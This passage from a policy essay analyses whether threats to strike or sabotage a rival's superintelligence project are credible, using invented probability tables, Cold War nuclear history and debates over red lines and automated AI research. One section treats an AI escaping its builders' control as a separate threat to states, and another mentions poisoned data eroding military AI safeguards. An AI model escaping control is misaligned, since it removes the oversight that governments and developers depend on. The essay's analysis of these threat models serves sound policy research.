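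Pimpale's numbers don't quite support this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, until AI brings the interceptor down to $100,000. That is a hundredfold saving, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. In the accounts he examines from two rocket companies, research and overheads make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, a tenfold saving would also require much cheaper manufacturing and parts. He expects some of that, and a rich country that had already destroyed most of the missiles on the ground might accept paying as much to stop each remaining missile as it cost to build. But Pimpale offers no answer to Fearon's point about smuggled bombs.

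Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more worried about speed. If AI progress turned into military advantage faster than other states could adapt, those states' nuclear forces might be vulnerable for a time. They told 80,000 Hours that a milder version of this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites and could respond, but it might not notice that American computers had become much better at interpreting intelligence the United States already collected.

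An attacker might not need a perfect strike, either. The American government has long wanted to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, though many academics think that losing even a few would be too terrible for any leader to risk. If AI reduced America's likely losses from twenty cities towards two, American threats against China would become more believable. Fearon would reply that China could protect its weapons better in the meantime, which seems likely if the change takes ten years but much less likely if it takes six months.

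### Three conditions for losing everything

Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a country uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. For America to trample China, such an advantage has to be possible, America has to be on course to get one, and America has to want to use it that way. Patell and Guest attribute to China doubts about all three conditions.

Because all three must hold, the doubts multiply. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 0.5 chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. If it is, they think there is a 0.5 chance that America is on course for one. If America gets one, they think there is a 0.4 chance that it would destroy the Chinese state. The danger is then:

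0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1

So r is at most 0.1. If q is 0.3, as in the earlier example, a strike creates at least three times as much danger as it removes, so a threat to carry it out is hard to believe.

These numbers are invented, and moderate changes to them reverse the answer:

| Chinese leaders' view | Advantage is possible | America is on course | America would use it | Danger | Could a strike make sense at q = 0.3? |
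|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | No |
| Doubtful, then reassured | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | No |
| Alarmed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 | Yes, if it removes over two-thirds of the danger |

People in the alarmed row think each condition is fairly likely, but they aren't certain of any. It's easy to make a danger look small by splitting it into enough uncertain steps, and the steps here are probably connected, since a leader who believes a decisive advantage is possible will more readily believe that Washington is pursuing one.

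The last condition is the hardest to judge. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons. This is some reason for optimism, although the American arsenal was small at first. Delaney adds that even if a decisive advantage made America sure to win, it might think that destroying the Chinese state was not worth the lost trade, the diverted resources, or the loss of the few cities that a surviving Chinese missile might hit.

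However, Patell and Guest count only threats to a country's existence. China might also fear having to give up its claim to Taiwan, which could happen without its existence being threatened. But a threat to risk nuclear war over Taiwan would be about something less than survival, so it is open to the objection Kaufmann made to massive retaliation in 1954.

### An AI that nobody controls

Fearon acknowledges that his argument is limited, saying he has no considered views on AI systems that threaten the world by acting on their own. A state that lost control of its AI could endanger everyone without planning a disarming strike, and threats of nuclear retaliation might not deter the AI, which has no population or cities to protect.

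Loss of control therefore has to go into the sum separately. Let c be the chance that an American project escapes control and ruins China, and suppose the danger is otherwise 0.1, as in the doubtful row. The total danger is:

c + (1 − c) × 0.1

This exceeds 0.3 only if c is more than about 0.22. So a Chinese leader who thought nuclear deterrence would hold, and who mostly trusted American intentions, could still have reason to strike if he thought there was a one in four chance that the Americans would lose control. The case for a strike would then depend on AI safety, and Fearon's submarines and decoys have no bearing on that.

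This is the best reply to the nuclear sceptics, but it has problems too. A strike on one project doesn't make the next one safe. If China bombed an American project and continued its own, it would have replaced one risk of losing control with another. Sabotage might even make an accident more likely. The Modern War Institute essay warns that poisoned data and false signals could erode the safeguards of a military AI, and saboteurs who tampered with a rival's training run might do something similar by mistake. A strike makes most sense if the attacker is prepared to stop its own project as well, but most of the states that could carry one out are also racing.

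### Why reassurance makes threats less believable

If the United States persuades China that it probably wouldn't use a decisive advantage to destroy the Chinese state, the danger falls from 0.1 to 0.05, as the reassured row in the table shows. China then has less reason to attack, and the United States, knowing this, has less reason to expect an attack.

Patell and Guest want this result because it makes preventive war less likely. They compare it to times in the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. But it is awkward for people who want threats to slow the race. MAIM can restrain America only if China is frightened enough to act, so the more trustworthy America seems, the freer it is to keep racing. A cynical government could promise restraint just to gain that freedom.

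Reassurance also doesn't prevent loss of control, since a government can sincerely mean no harm and still lose control of its AI. If promises reassured China about American intentions, they might remove a threat that had been making the American project more cautious. The promises help only if war is the larger danger, or if America is careful for other reasons.

Reassurance would probably be partial. Public promises work best when someone will punish a leader for breaking them, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for America to trample a rival even if it later wanted to. These would be more convincing, but the strongest versions depend on technology that doesn't exist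 yet. Private companies make reassurance harder still. When Google DeepMind built a program that could beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power. A careful statement from the White House may do little to reassure a rival if an American AI company is boasting about dominance.

### Acting on the worst case

Uncertainty lowers r but not to zero, and governments sometimes act without good odds. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what leaders believe about it. Chinese leaders who expect a disarming strike may attack even if such a strike is impossible. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) recommends worst-case thinking to American officials, but as a way to plan for a crisis, not as a reason to start one.

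Worst-case thinking is a poor guide to whether to strike, because both striking and holding back have a worst case. A leader who treats a 0.1 chance of subjugation as certain ought to treat a 0.3 chance of nuclear war the same way, which leaves him no closer to a decision. Fearon writes that if governments had to guard against every capability that physics permits, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Winter-Levy thinks nuclear war would weigh more heavily on leaders than losing a race to superintelligence, because states know what nuclear war looks like and can only guess what losing the race would be like.

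Mueller and his colleagues at RAND, including Zachary Burdette, think leaders will usually choose not to attack. The two men wrote "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't" with two others in 2025. Mueller argues that a war needs both a motive and a failure of deterrence, and that people who worry about AI tend to discuss only the motive. Instead of attacking, China could let the Americans do the expensive research, steal what it could, and try to make better use of the results.

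Still, a threat can deter even if it is unlikely to be carried out. The state building superintelligence doesn't know which row of the table describes its rival. If Washington thought there was a one in five chance that Chinese leaders were in the alarmed row and would launch missiles, it would have to take that seriously. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, and a 60% chance that an alarmed China would cause a serious delay, mostly by means short of missiles. Multiplying these gives about a 42% chance that China would be alarmed and cause a serious delay.

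A threat that works this way is dangerous because the builder thinks an attack is unlikely and may well go ahead, only to find out that its rival was more frightened than it had guessed.

The uncertainty objection is therefore strong when an attack carries a large risk of war, and much weaker when that risk is small. If covert sabotage removed half of a 0.1 danger and had a 0.01 chance of leading to a ruinous war, r would be 0.05 and q only 0.01. Even a government that doubted the danger could think the sabotage worthwhile.

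### What RAND's researchers would do instead

Mueller and a RAND colleague, David Frelinger, have proposed an alternative to threats of this kind in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They model their alternative on the Cold War developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. In the jargon of the time, a force that could "ride out" an attack could absorb it and still fight back.

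They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little. They also want the country to develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce, so that falling behind for a while would not be a disaster. Their priority is to avoid a catastrophe on the way to advanced AI and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

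According to Mueller's 2025 chapter, resilience might involve hiding data centres, hardening them, defending them, or keeping spare capacity, including in allied countries. This is expensive, and a country pays most of the cost whether or not anyone attacks. The money may also be wasted if one weak point remains, since an attacker can choose where to strike.

Michael Mazarr, who is also at RAND, thinks the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM would do the opposite by keeping both sides constantly ready to strike first. His plan, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also centres on resilience, and it calls for the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects.

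These proposals would make threats against AI projects less credible. A hardened project loses less in a strike, and a country that can counter its rival's new weapons has less to fear from them, so r falls in both cases. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want data centres kept out of bunkers. Which advice is better depends largely on which danger is greater. If the main danger is that governments start a war out of fear of an advantage that might never have existed, resilience is the better protection. If it is loss of control, resilience does little to prevent it because it doesn't slow the race, and hardened data centres would make a reckless project harder to stop.

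## The Gaullist doubt about risking destruction for oneself or for an ally

A superintelligence project might endanger many states that could not attack it themselves and would have to ask a stronger ally to do so. In 1961, discussing nuclear weapons and the defence of Europe, Charles de Gaulle told President Kennedy that he doubted a protector would risk destruction for an ally. His reasoning also bears on AI, since it implies that a state's threat is more believable when it acts for itself than when it acts for an ally.

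### De Gaulle's question to Kennedy

Kennedy visited Paris from 31 May to 2 June 1961. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), de Gaulle told him that when NATO was founded, only America had a serious nuclear arsenal, so it could promise to defend Europe without putting itself in much danger. By 1961 each superpower could destroy the other, and de Gaulle thought an American president would find it extremely difficult to order the use of nuclear weapons. He expected America to use them only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. He said the same would be true of the Soviet Union, and of France once it had a nuclear force.

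People usually shorten de Gaulle's question to whether America would risk New York for Paris. The American record, parts of which remain secret, does not contain those words, but it does show his doubt. Kennedy said that defending Europe and defending the United States were the same thing, because losing Europe's people and resources would mean certain defeat. "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," de Gaulle replied, and then asked whether anyone could be certain. He argued that because Washington was talking about raising the threshold for nuclear use, there had to be cases in which it would not use nuclear weapons, and Europeans did not know which. He added that in Kennedy's place he would not know either.

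Kennedy said he wanted a higher threshold for using nuclear weapons in order to keep control. Some American battalions had nuclear weapons and might have used one in a local clash over Berlin. He also cited the Korean War as a reason for confidence, since America had entered it without hesitating. Kaufmann had drawn a less reassuring lesson from that war, because America sent troops but did not use its nuclear weapons.

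Kennedy asked in turn how France would convince the Germans that it would use its own bomb for them. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic. That is a reasonable answer, but in giving it he conceded that a guarantee is credible only to the extent that the protector has its own stake in the outcome.

In the invented AI example, a strike that removed a risk (r) of 0.5 and created a risk (q) of 0.3 made sense for a state protecting itself, because it avoided an expected loss of 50 and created one of 30. Suppose that the project endangers an ally instead, and that the protector values the ally's survival at 20. The strike now avoids an expected loss of only 10, but it still creates one of 30, because a ruinous war would destroy the protector whoever it was fighting for. The strike makes sense only if q is below 0.1. The ally may well value its own survival at 100,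 but the protector decides whether to strike.

### Gallois and the French bomb

The French nuclear programme is older than de Gaulle's presidency. IRIS (2026), a French research institute, dates the political decision to 1954 and attributes French deterrence less to mistrust of America than to a view of alliances as "useful, but never absolute". The Robert Schuman Foundation's *French nuclear deterrence and Europe* gives more weight to doubts about the American commitment. It also mentions the Suez crisis of 1956, which left French leaders worried about nuclear blackmail. The two accounts are compatible if the programme began as insurance and became more urgent once Soviet missiles could reach America. The first Soviet long-range test, in 1957, showed that this was coming.

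At a press conference in January 1963, reprinted by von Merkatz (1964) in *Political union of Europe*, de Gaulle said that nobody, "particularly in America", could say whether, when or how American nuclear weapons would defend Europe. He cited the Cuban missile crisis of the previous autumn as a sign that the United States now put its own defence first. He still wanted the alliance, along with a French nuclear force.

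Pierre Gallois supplied much of the theory. As an air force colonel on NATO's staff, he briefed de Gaulle on massive retaliation for about five hours one night in April 1956. He set out his own views in a 1960 book, which appeared in English as *The Balance of Terror*.

Gallois reasoned that an aggressor compares the prize with the punishment. France could therefore deter Moscow with a smaller arsenal than the Soviet one, as long as it could do more damage than conquering France was worth. The aggressor would also consider the chance that the threat was empty. Kirkus Reviews gives Gallois's formula as the value of the weapons multiplied by the threatened nation's intention to use them. A country fighting for its existence would have a much stronger intention to use them than an ally across an ocean.

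Some invented numbers show how a small force might then deter better than a large one. Suppose the Soviet Union valued the conquest of France at 5, on a scale where 100 is its own destruction:

| Who threatens to retaliate | Damage if it does | Chance that it does | Expected punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 100 | 0.04 | 4 |
| France | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |

The American threat is slightly smaller than the prize, and the French threat is twice as large as the prize. De Gaulle adopted the principle, saying that "deterrence is proportional to the stake" (quoted in Fried, 2026, *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*).

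France kept threatening massive retaliation after Washington had moved to flexible response. Its threat was much like Dulles's, but France's own existence was at stake, which makes it the closest historical match to the survival argument about AI. Gallois and the defenders of MAIM both expect a desperate state to do things that one with less at stake would not.

The high stakes that make a threatened state more willing to attack also make the builder harder to deter. The prize in an AI race could be much larger than France. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, the builder might value it at 50 rather than 5, and an expected punishment of 10 would not be enough of a deterrent.

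*Unfit for purpose*, a study based on newly examined archives and technical analysis, finds that the weapons France bought and deployed before 1974 did not follow a precise grand design or meet the requirements of strategic rationality. That France built a nuclear force is therefore weak evidence that Gallois was right.

### Aron's reply

The political scientist Raymond Aron wrote the foreword to the English edition of Gallois's book but did not accept its main conclusion. In *The Great Debate* (English edition, 1965), he objected that a small nuclear state would be committing suicide if it carried out such a threat against the Soviet Union. Soviet retaliation would destroy France, so France could not save itself by firing. Time's *Also Current* (1965), a short review of the book, describes Aron's picture of the great powers as a "war of bluff" in which strategists insist that nobody must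 ever call the bluff. The reviewer at Kirkus similarly complained that Gallois's strategy seemed to require "a permanent poker game".

A threat against an AI project can lack credibility for the same reason. If the builder is almost sure to retaliate with nuclear weapons, q might be 0.8 instead of 0.3. The strike would still avoid an expected loss of 50, but it would create an expected loss of 80.

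In one respect the French threat was harder to believe than a threat against an AI project. France would have fired only after a Soviet invasion had begun, and destroying Moscow would not have driven the troops out, so the r of a French strike was close to zero. A strike on an unfinished AI project might at least prevent the loss. France had also been occupied from 1940 to 1944, so its leaders knew that a country can recover from conquest.

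French leaders seem to have taken Aron's point seriously. In private, de Gaulle avoided promising to answer a conventional invasion the same way as a nuclear one. In 1969 his chief of staff, Michel Fourquet, rejected an "all or nothing" approach. French doctrine still allows the president to order one limited nuclear strike as a final warning, as Fried explains. If having its survival at stake had been enough to make France's all-out threat believable, France would have had less need for a warning strike.

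Gallois's supporters replied that the threat only had to be possible. They pointed out that Moscow might not destroy a country it was trying to acquire, and that a cautious Soviet leader would not risk losing Leningrad by counting on a French president to act sensibly while his country was being overrun. This seems right, but only about whether Moscow would dare to assume that France wouldn't fire, which was Gallois's question. Aron was asking whether France would be wise to fire.

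But unlike that French president, leaders deciding whether to attack an AI project would not be responding to an invasion, and they would have to order the first missiles fired. That makes it harder to believe they would act against their own interests out of desperation.

### How de Gaulle's allies answered him

Luebkemeier (2025), writing for the German research institute SWP, lists three requirements for a promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons. The adversary must find it credible, the protector must find it tolerable, and the ally must find it reassuring. America tried several ways to meet these requirements, and some would be much easier to apply to AI than others.

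Kennedy told de Gaulle that American troops were in Europe partly so that any Soviet attack on the allies would automatically be an attack on the United States. Schelling wrote that the small garrison in Berlin could not stop the Soviet army, but that its soldiers could die and Washington could hardly ignore their deaths. Troops stationed with an ally raise the protector's loss if the ally is attacked. In the example above, a strike on the ally's behalf makes sense once that loss passes 60.

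This has no good counterpart for AI. A rival can build superintelligence without crossing a border, so American soldiers in Japan do not stand in the way of a data centre in western China. An ally that hosts American data centres gives Washington something to lose if somebody attacks them, which helps to protect those data centres but does not help Washington threaten a rival's project.

Kennedy also raised the idea of placing some American nuclear weapons under NATO's control. De Gaulle said nobody would believe that a country would give others control of such weapons. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) for their closing meeting records a more modest offer by Kennedy to consult France before using nuclear weapons anywhere, unless an imminent attack threatened America's survival. De Gaulle welcomed this. He also had no objection to giving NATO American Polaris missiles,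 but thought it would change little because America would still control them.

By February 1963 Kennedy was offering the allies influence over a multinational nuclear force. He admitted that polling 15 nations at a moment of peril would be hard, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Arms in Europe*. De Gaulle had already refused to join. In theory France could have taken its weapons back in an emergency, but de Gaulle doubted that it could do so during a nuclear war. He feared that the attempt might leave the weapons unusable when France needed them most.

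NATO settled on a compromise that is still in place. The United States keeps B61 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and allied pilots train to drop them. Fried notes that any use would require both American authorisation and the host's involvement. An ally can therefore refuse to take part but cannot force the United States to use the bombs.

Allies would find it easier to share control of sabotage than of nuclear weapons. Their intelligence agencies could watch a project together, agree on red lines, and each carry out part of an operation. An ally with good hackers could also act alone if Washington hesitated, which West Germany could never have done with an American bomb.

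Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, said that American retaliation needed only 5% credibility to deter the Russians but 95% to reassure the Europeans. If national destruction counts as a loss of 100, a 5% chance of it is an expected loss of 5, which is enough to outweigh a modest gain. For an ally, the same figure means a 95% chance that its protector will abandon it. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais similarly argues, according to Nonfiction.fr, that what the other side believes matters more than whether the Americans are really prepared to act.

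This is probably the best answer to de Gaulle, since it means his doubt could be correct and still not encourage an attack. But it holds only if the punishment is terrible and the prize is limited. If an American missile strike would do a Chinese AI project 20 units of harm on the same scale, a 5% chance of a strike is an expected loss of only 1, and the prize may be enormous. Yet an ally would need as much reassurance as ever.

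NATO outlasted the Soviet Union. France left the integrated military command in the 1960s but remained an ally, and most members never built nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that allies can live with a doubtful guarantee for decades, but weaker evidence that America would have kept its word, because Moscow never invaded and may never have meant to. NATO also had forty years of exercises and crises in which to build trust, whereas a guarantee against a rival's superintelligence might have to work the first time, within a few months of a warning.

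### France in Kennedy's place

Kennedy's question to de Gaulle about the Germans has become a practical one. President Emmanuel Macron has been offering European allies a larger part in French deterrence as they worry, Space War reports, about Washington's "wavering commitment to Europe".

In May 2025 Macron set two conditions: France would not pay for other countries' security, and arrangements with allies must not come at the expense of its own defence. In July 2025 France and Britain agreed in the Northwood Declaration to coordinate their nuclear policies and operations. In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992 and a policy of "forward deterrence". OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) explains that allies would join French nuclear exercises and that French strategic aircraft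 could deploy temporarily to Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden. French aircraft on a Polish airfield would give France something to lose there, a little like Kennedy's troops, although the aircraft would not stay.

Macron did not promise to use nuclear weapons for any ally. According to ICDS (2026), an Estonian research institute, the allies had hoped for reassurance and a clearer doctrine, but he said France could not define its vital interests in advance. Only the French president would decide. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity* says the fundamentals have not changed in more than sixty years. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) likewise describes his offer as a clarification of Gaullist policy, not a revolution.

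Fried calls the result a "credibility paradox", in which France says its weapons can protect Europe but refuses any binding commitment to use them. She thinks Poland and the Baltic states have no more tangible a guarantee than they had before the speech. The Baltic states, Finland and Norway, which all border Russia, are not even on the list of partners.

Macron was much firmer about France itself. Il Sole 24 Ore quotes him as saying he would "not hesitate for a moment" to take the decisions needed to protect France's vital interests. Speeches are weak evidence of what a president would do in a war, but Macron kept his freedom to do nothing for his allies even though he had good reason to sound resolute on their behalf. France therefore now treats its neighbours much as de Gaulle expected America to treat France.

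### An ally that asks Washington to strike

If Japan learned that China was close to superintelligence and asked the United States to destroy the project, the response would depend mainly on whether American leaders were frightened too.

If American leaders think China will dominate everyone or lose control of its AI, their own survival is at stake. The calculation then favours a strike by 50 to 30, and they hardly need a request from Japan. In this case de Gaulle's doubt disappears, because Kennedy's claim that America and its allies face the same danger would be literally true. An AI that nobody controls, for example, would threaten America as well as its allies in Europe and Asia.

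But Washington might feel safe because it had a better AI of its own or trusted its nuclear forces to protect it. It would then stand to lose only an ally. Launching missiles would avoid an expected loss of 10 and create one of 30, so it would probably refuse. It might well agree to covert sabotage, though. If that had an r of only 0.2 but a q of 0.01, it would avoid an expected loss of 4 and create one of 1. A Japanese government could therefore reasonably count on American hacking even if it couldn't count on American bombing.

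The ally is in a worse position if the project it fears is American, since it can't ask the United States to attack its own project. De Gaulle once said in private that a nuclear force was as useful for deterring "an abusive protector" as for deterring an aggressor. France and Britain have nuclear forces, but it is very hard to imagine either threatening a data centre in Texas, since it would lose American protection long before the threat stopped the project.

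### A nuclear power with weak AI

Russia fits Gallois's theory better than France ever did. It is far behind the United States and China in AI, but it has enough nuclear weapons to destroy either of them. It also has no leading AI project of its own to give up, so nobody could accuse it of attacking other countries' projects to win the race.

Russia would have two projects to worry about. Suppose the American and Chinese projects each have a 0.37 chance of ruining Russia, for a combined danger of about 0.6. Even a perfect strike on the American project would leave the Chinese one, so r would be only 0.23, and with a q of 0.3 the strike would be a mistake. Perfect strikes on both would remove the whole 0.6, but two separate 0.3 risks of a ruinous war combine to 0.51, so the strikes would only just make sense. If each project still had a 0.1 chance of ruining Russia afterwards, r would fall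 to about 0.41 and the strikes would no longer make sense.

Russia can also safely wait if Fearon is right that its arsenal would still protect it. If he is wrong, Moscow will eventually lose the weapons that make its threat frightening. So a Russian threat is most believable during the possibly short period when its missiles still work but its leaders expect them to stop working soon. A builder would have trouble telling when that period had begun, because it would depend on what Russian leaders believed about secret research in other countries.

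Gallois's logic would hold up better for a narrower threat. Russia could threaten to use nuclear weapons if anyone tried to disarm it, which is close to what nuclear states already imply. That threat is believable, but it would deter others from using a superintelligence against Russia, not from building one.

### States without nuclear weapons

Most countries have neither a leading AI project nor nuclear weapons. Their intention to resist may be as strong as anyone's, but the value of their weapons is close to zero, so the product of the two in Gallois's formula is also close to zero. Attacking would also be more dangerous for them, because a nuclear power could bomb them in return without fearing for its own cities.

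They can still make less violent threats. A small state with a capable intelligence service could sabotage a training run. A few countries could apply pressure more openly. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and refusing to sell them would slow a project without any risk of a nuclear reply. If the project were American, however, the Netherlands would be antagonizing the country that protects it.

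Otherwise these states must rely on another country's promise. Kennedy warned de Gaulle that if only the larger European powers had their own bombs, the other allies would drift towards neutrality until the alliance fell apart. Some states might instead follow France and build nuclear weapons. A bomb could protect them from invasion by a country with superintelligence, if Fearon is right, but it would not help against an AI that had escaped everyone's control.

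## Whether any single step toward superintelligence would be worth a war

AI companies release better models every few months, so a worried government would see a long series of improvements. The calculations so far have instead treated superintelligence as a single event that a strike either prevents or fails to prevent. If each improvement adds only a little danger, a threat to start a war over one resembles the threats that Kaufmann thought nobody would believe.

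### Small steps that add up

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a project needs twenty steps to reach superintelligence, and that each adds 0.03 to the chance that it eventually ruins a rival state, for a total of 0.6, as in the earlier example. If ruin counts as a loss of 100, preventing one step avoids an expected loss of 3, while a strike with a 0.3 chance of starting a ruinous war creates an expected loss of 30. A government that weighed each step separately would let all twenty pass, and so accept an expected loss of 60 to avoid a loss of 30.

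Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive more or less through "a thousand incremental steps", with some abilities far ahead of others. He doubts that intelligence alone will bring quick results in fields as complicated as biology or strategic decision-making. Even where AI helps a great deal, testing the discoveries and manufacturing the products will often take years. He concludes that no single moment will let one state dominate the rest, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. He concedes that one profound threshold would change this, and that leaders who wrongly expected such a threshold might still act on that belief.

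Mazarr may be right about how progress will look, but a government would be mistaken to weigh each step separately. Destroying a project also prevents later steps, at least for a while. The government should therefore compare the risk of war with all the danger still to come, and the result depends on when the danger arises.

Each step might carry its own risk, for instance if every new model had some chance of escaping control. Alternatively, the steps might be harmless in themselves and lead to one dangerous result, such as a decisive strategic advantage. The following figures assume a strike that would stop the project for good:

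| Steps completed | Danger still to come if each step carries its own 0.03 risk | Danger still to come if all of it arrives at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 19 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The separate risks combine to 0.46 rather than adding up to 0.6 because a state can be ruined only once. If danger arrives step by step, a strike with a q of 0.3 makes sense only during about the first eight steps. After that, the state has survived most of the risk and does better to live with the rest. So the state would have to fight while the AI was still unimpressive, when few people would believe it was willing to. If the danger all arrives at the end, a strike makes sense at any time before then, and the state can wait as long as it expects another chance to strike.

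Domination by a rival is closer to the second case. Loss of control probably lies between the two, since an accident could happen at any step but would do more harm with a more capable AI.

A defender of massive retaliation could have reasoned the same way about border provinces, since losing enough of them might eventually have left America isolated. But America would still have had its bombers after each loss, whereas a state facing a superintelligence project may run out of chances to stop it. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues treated this as a weakness of MAIM, because a builder that could prevent an attack by finishing first has a reason to hurry.

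### The last chance to strike

If the danger comes at the end, the government should ask at each step whether it will still be able to strike later. As long as it will, it loses very little by letting another step pass, because the project may stall, the rival may agree to stop, or the evidence may become clearer. Once it can no longer wait, it must either strike or accept the whole danger, and the earlier calculation, which favoured a strike by 50 to 30, applies. A threat to strike could therefore be quite believable at the eighteenth step even if nobody would have believed it at the third.

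A builder that understood this would complete the early steps and try to stop just before its rival's last chance. The threat might then prevent superintelligence without slowing the research that leads up to it. But the two governments would be relying on secret information to judge where that point was, and they could easily disagree.

How reliable would the threatened state's warning have to be? Suppose there is a one in four chance that the project will stall harmlessly, and a 0.8 danger of ruin if it doesn't, which averages out at 0.6. A strike removes five-sixths of the danger, as before, and has the same 0.3 chance of starting a ruinous war. The government then faces these expected losses:

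| What the government does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Strikes now | 40 |
| Waits, and always recognises its last chance | 32.5 |
| Waits, and misses its last chance half the time | 46 |
| Never strikes | 60 |

If the government could be sure of a warning before its last chance to strike, waiting would be better than striking now, because it would avoid a needless strike in the quarter of cases where the project stalls. Without that certainty, waiting risks missing the last chance, and on these numbers it is better only if the probability of missing it is below about 27%.

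Poor intelligence therefore makes an early attack more attractive. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, writes in AI Frontiers that a frightened state can wait for better information or attack on the information it has. Its rival knows this, so each side has a reason to move first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could cause premature attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models.

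Arnold doubts that intelligence agencies would be watching the right things. Chips and data centres are the obvious things to monitor, but a better algorithm can matter as much and is harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Washington might also see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence.

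The government also needs time to act on a warning. Suppose it needs three months to check a report, decide and prepare an attack. If the twenty steps take five years, one happens every three months, and the government will be one step behind. If the steps take one year, one happens every 18 days, and the government will be five steps behind. It would then have to decide five steps before the deadline. The speed of fully automated AI research therefore matters a great deal. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, while David Abecassis fears it would take only days or weeks.

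### Where to draw a red line

A red line is meant to solve the problem of small steps by singling out one of them in advance. *Refining MAIM* (Abecassis, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, April 2025) gives three requirements for a useful line. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, the threatener must be able to monitor the line, and both must know where it is.

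Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research is a poor choice of red line. It comes so late that there may be very little time between an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software, and a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. It also has no clear boundary, because AI speeds up researchers a little more with each new model. This allows what he calls "salami slicing", or advancing in steps too small to justify a response.

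Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make automated research possible, raises other problems. Companies can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not the company intended that. Companies can also make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to track all of this from outside the company.

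Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threatening state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. He would draw the red line for carrying it out much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, and he accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

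Such a line would be much easier to monitor, but a threat to enforce it might be harder to believe. A new chip factory is many steps away from superintelligence. A government that bombed one would have to be confident about everything that would follow, and it would usually have later chances to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive, but no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" also influence behaviour without defining every case. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat over something as vague as "AGI" would not work. But they think governments could clarify their lines through regular talks, add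 earlier ones once inspections were in place, and signal with mild attacks if talks failed.

The power grid is a weaker example than it looks. Rivals may have left it alone because they had little to gain from attacking it in peacetime, just as China may never have planned to invade Taiwan in 1958. Everybody would also notice a national blackout the day it happened, but automated research has no equivalent moment, and companies work in the unclear area around the line every day. A vague line may make a cautious builder stop early, but a builder that has passed a dozen places where the line might have been, with no response, will probably decide that the line is further ahead.

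Signalling with mild attacks is more convincing. Covert sabotage carries so little risk of war that even a step adding 0.03 to the danger could justify it, although sabotage may only delay the step.

### How automated AI research was by November 2026

Abecassis, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in 2025, when fully automated research was still a fairly distant prospect. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has since published figures on how much of its research Claude does. Its headline estimate was 26% (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget).

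The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how people and AI did them, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" a task means doing most of it from general instructions while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

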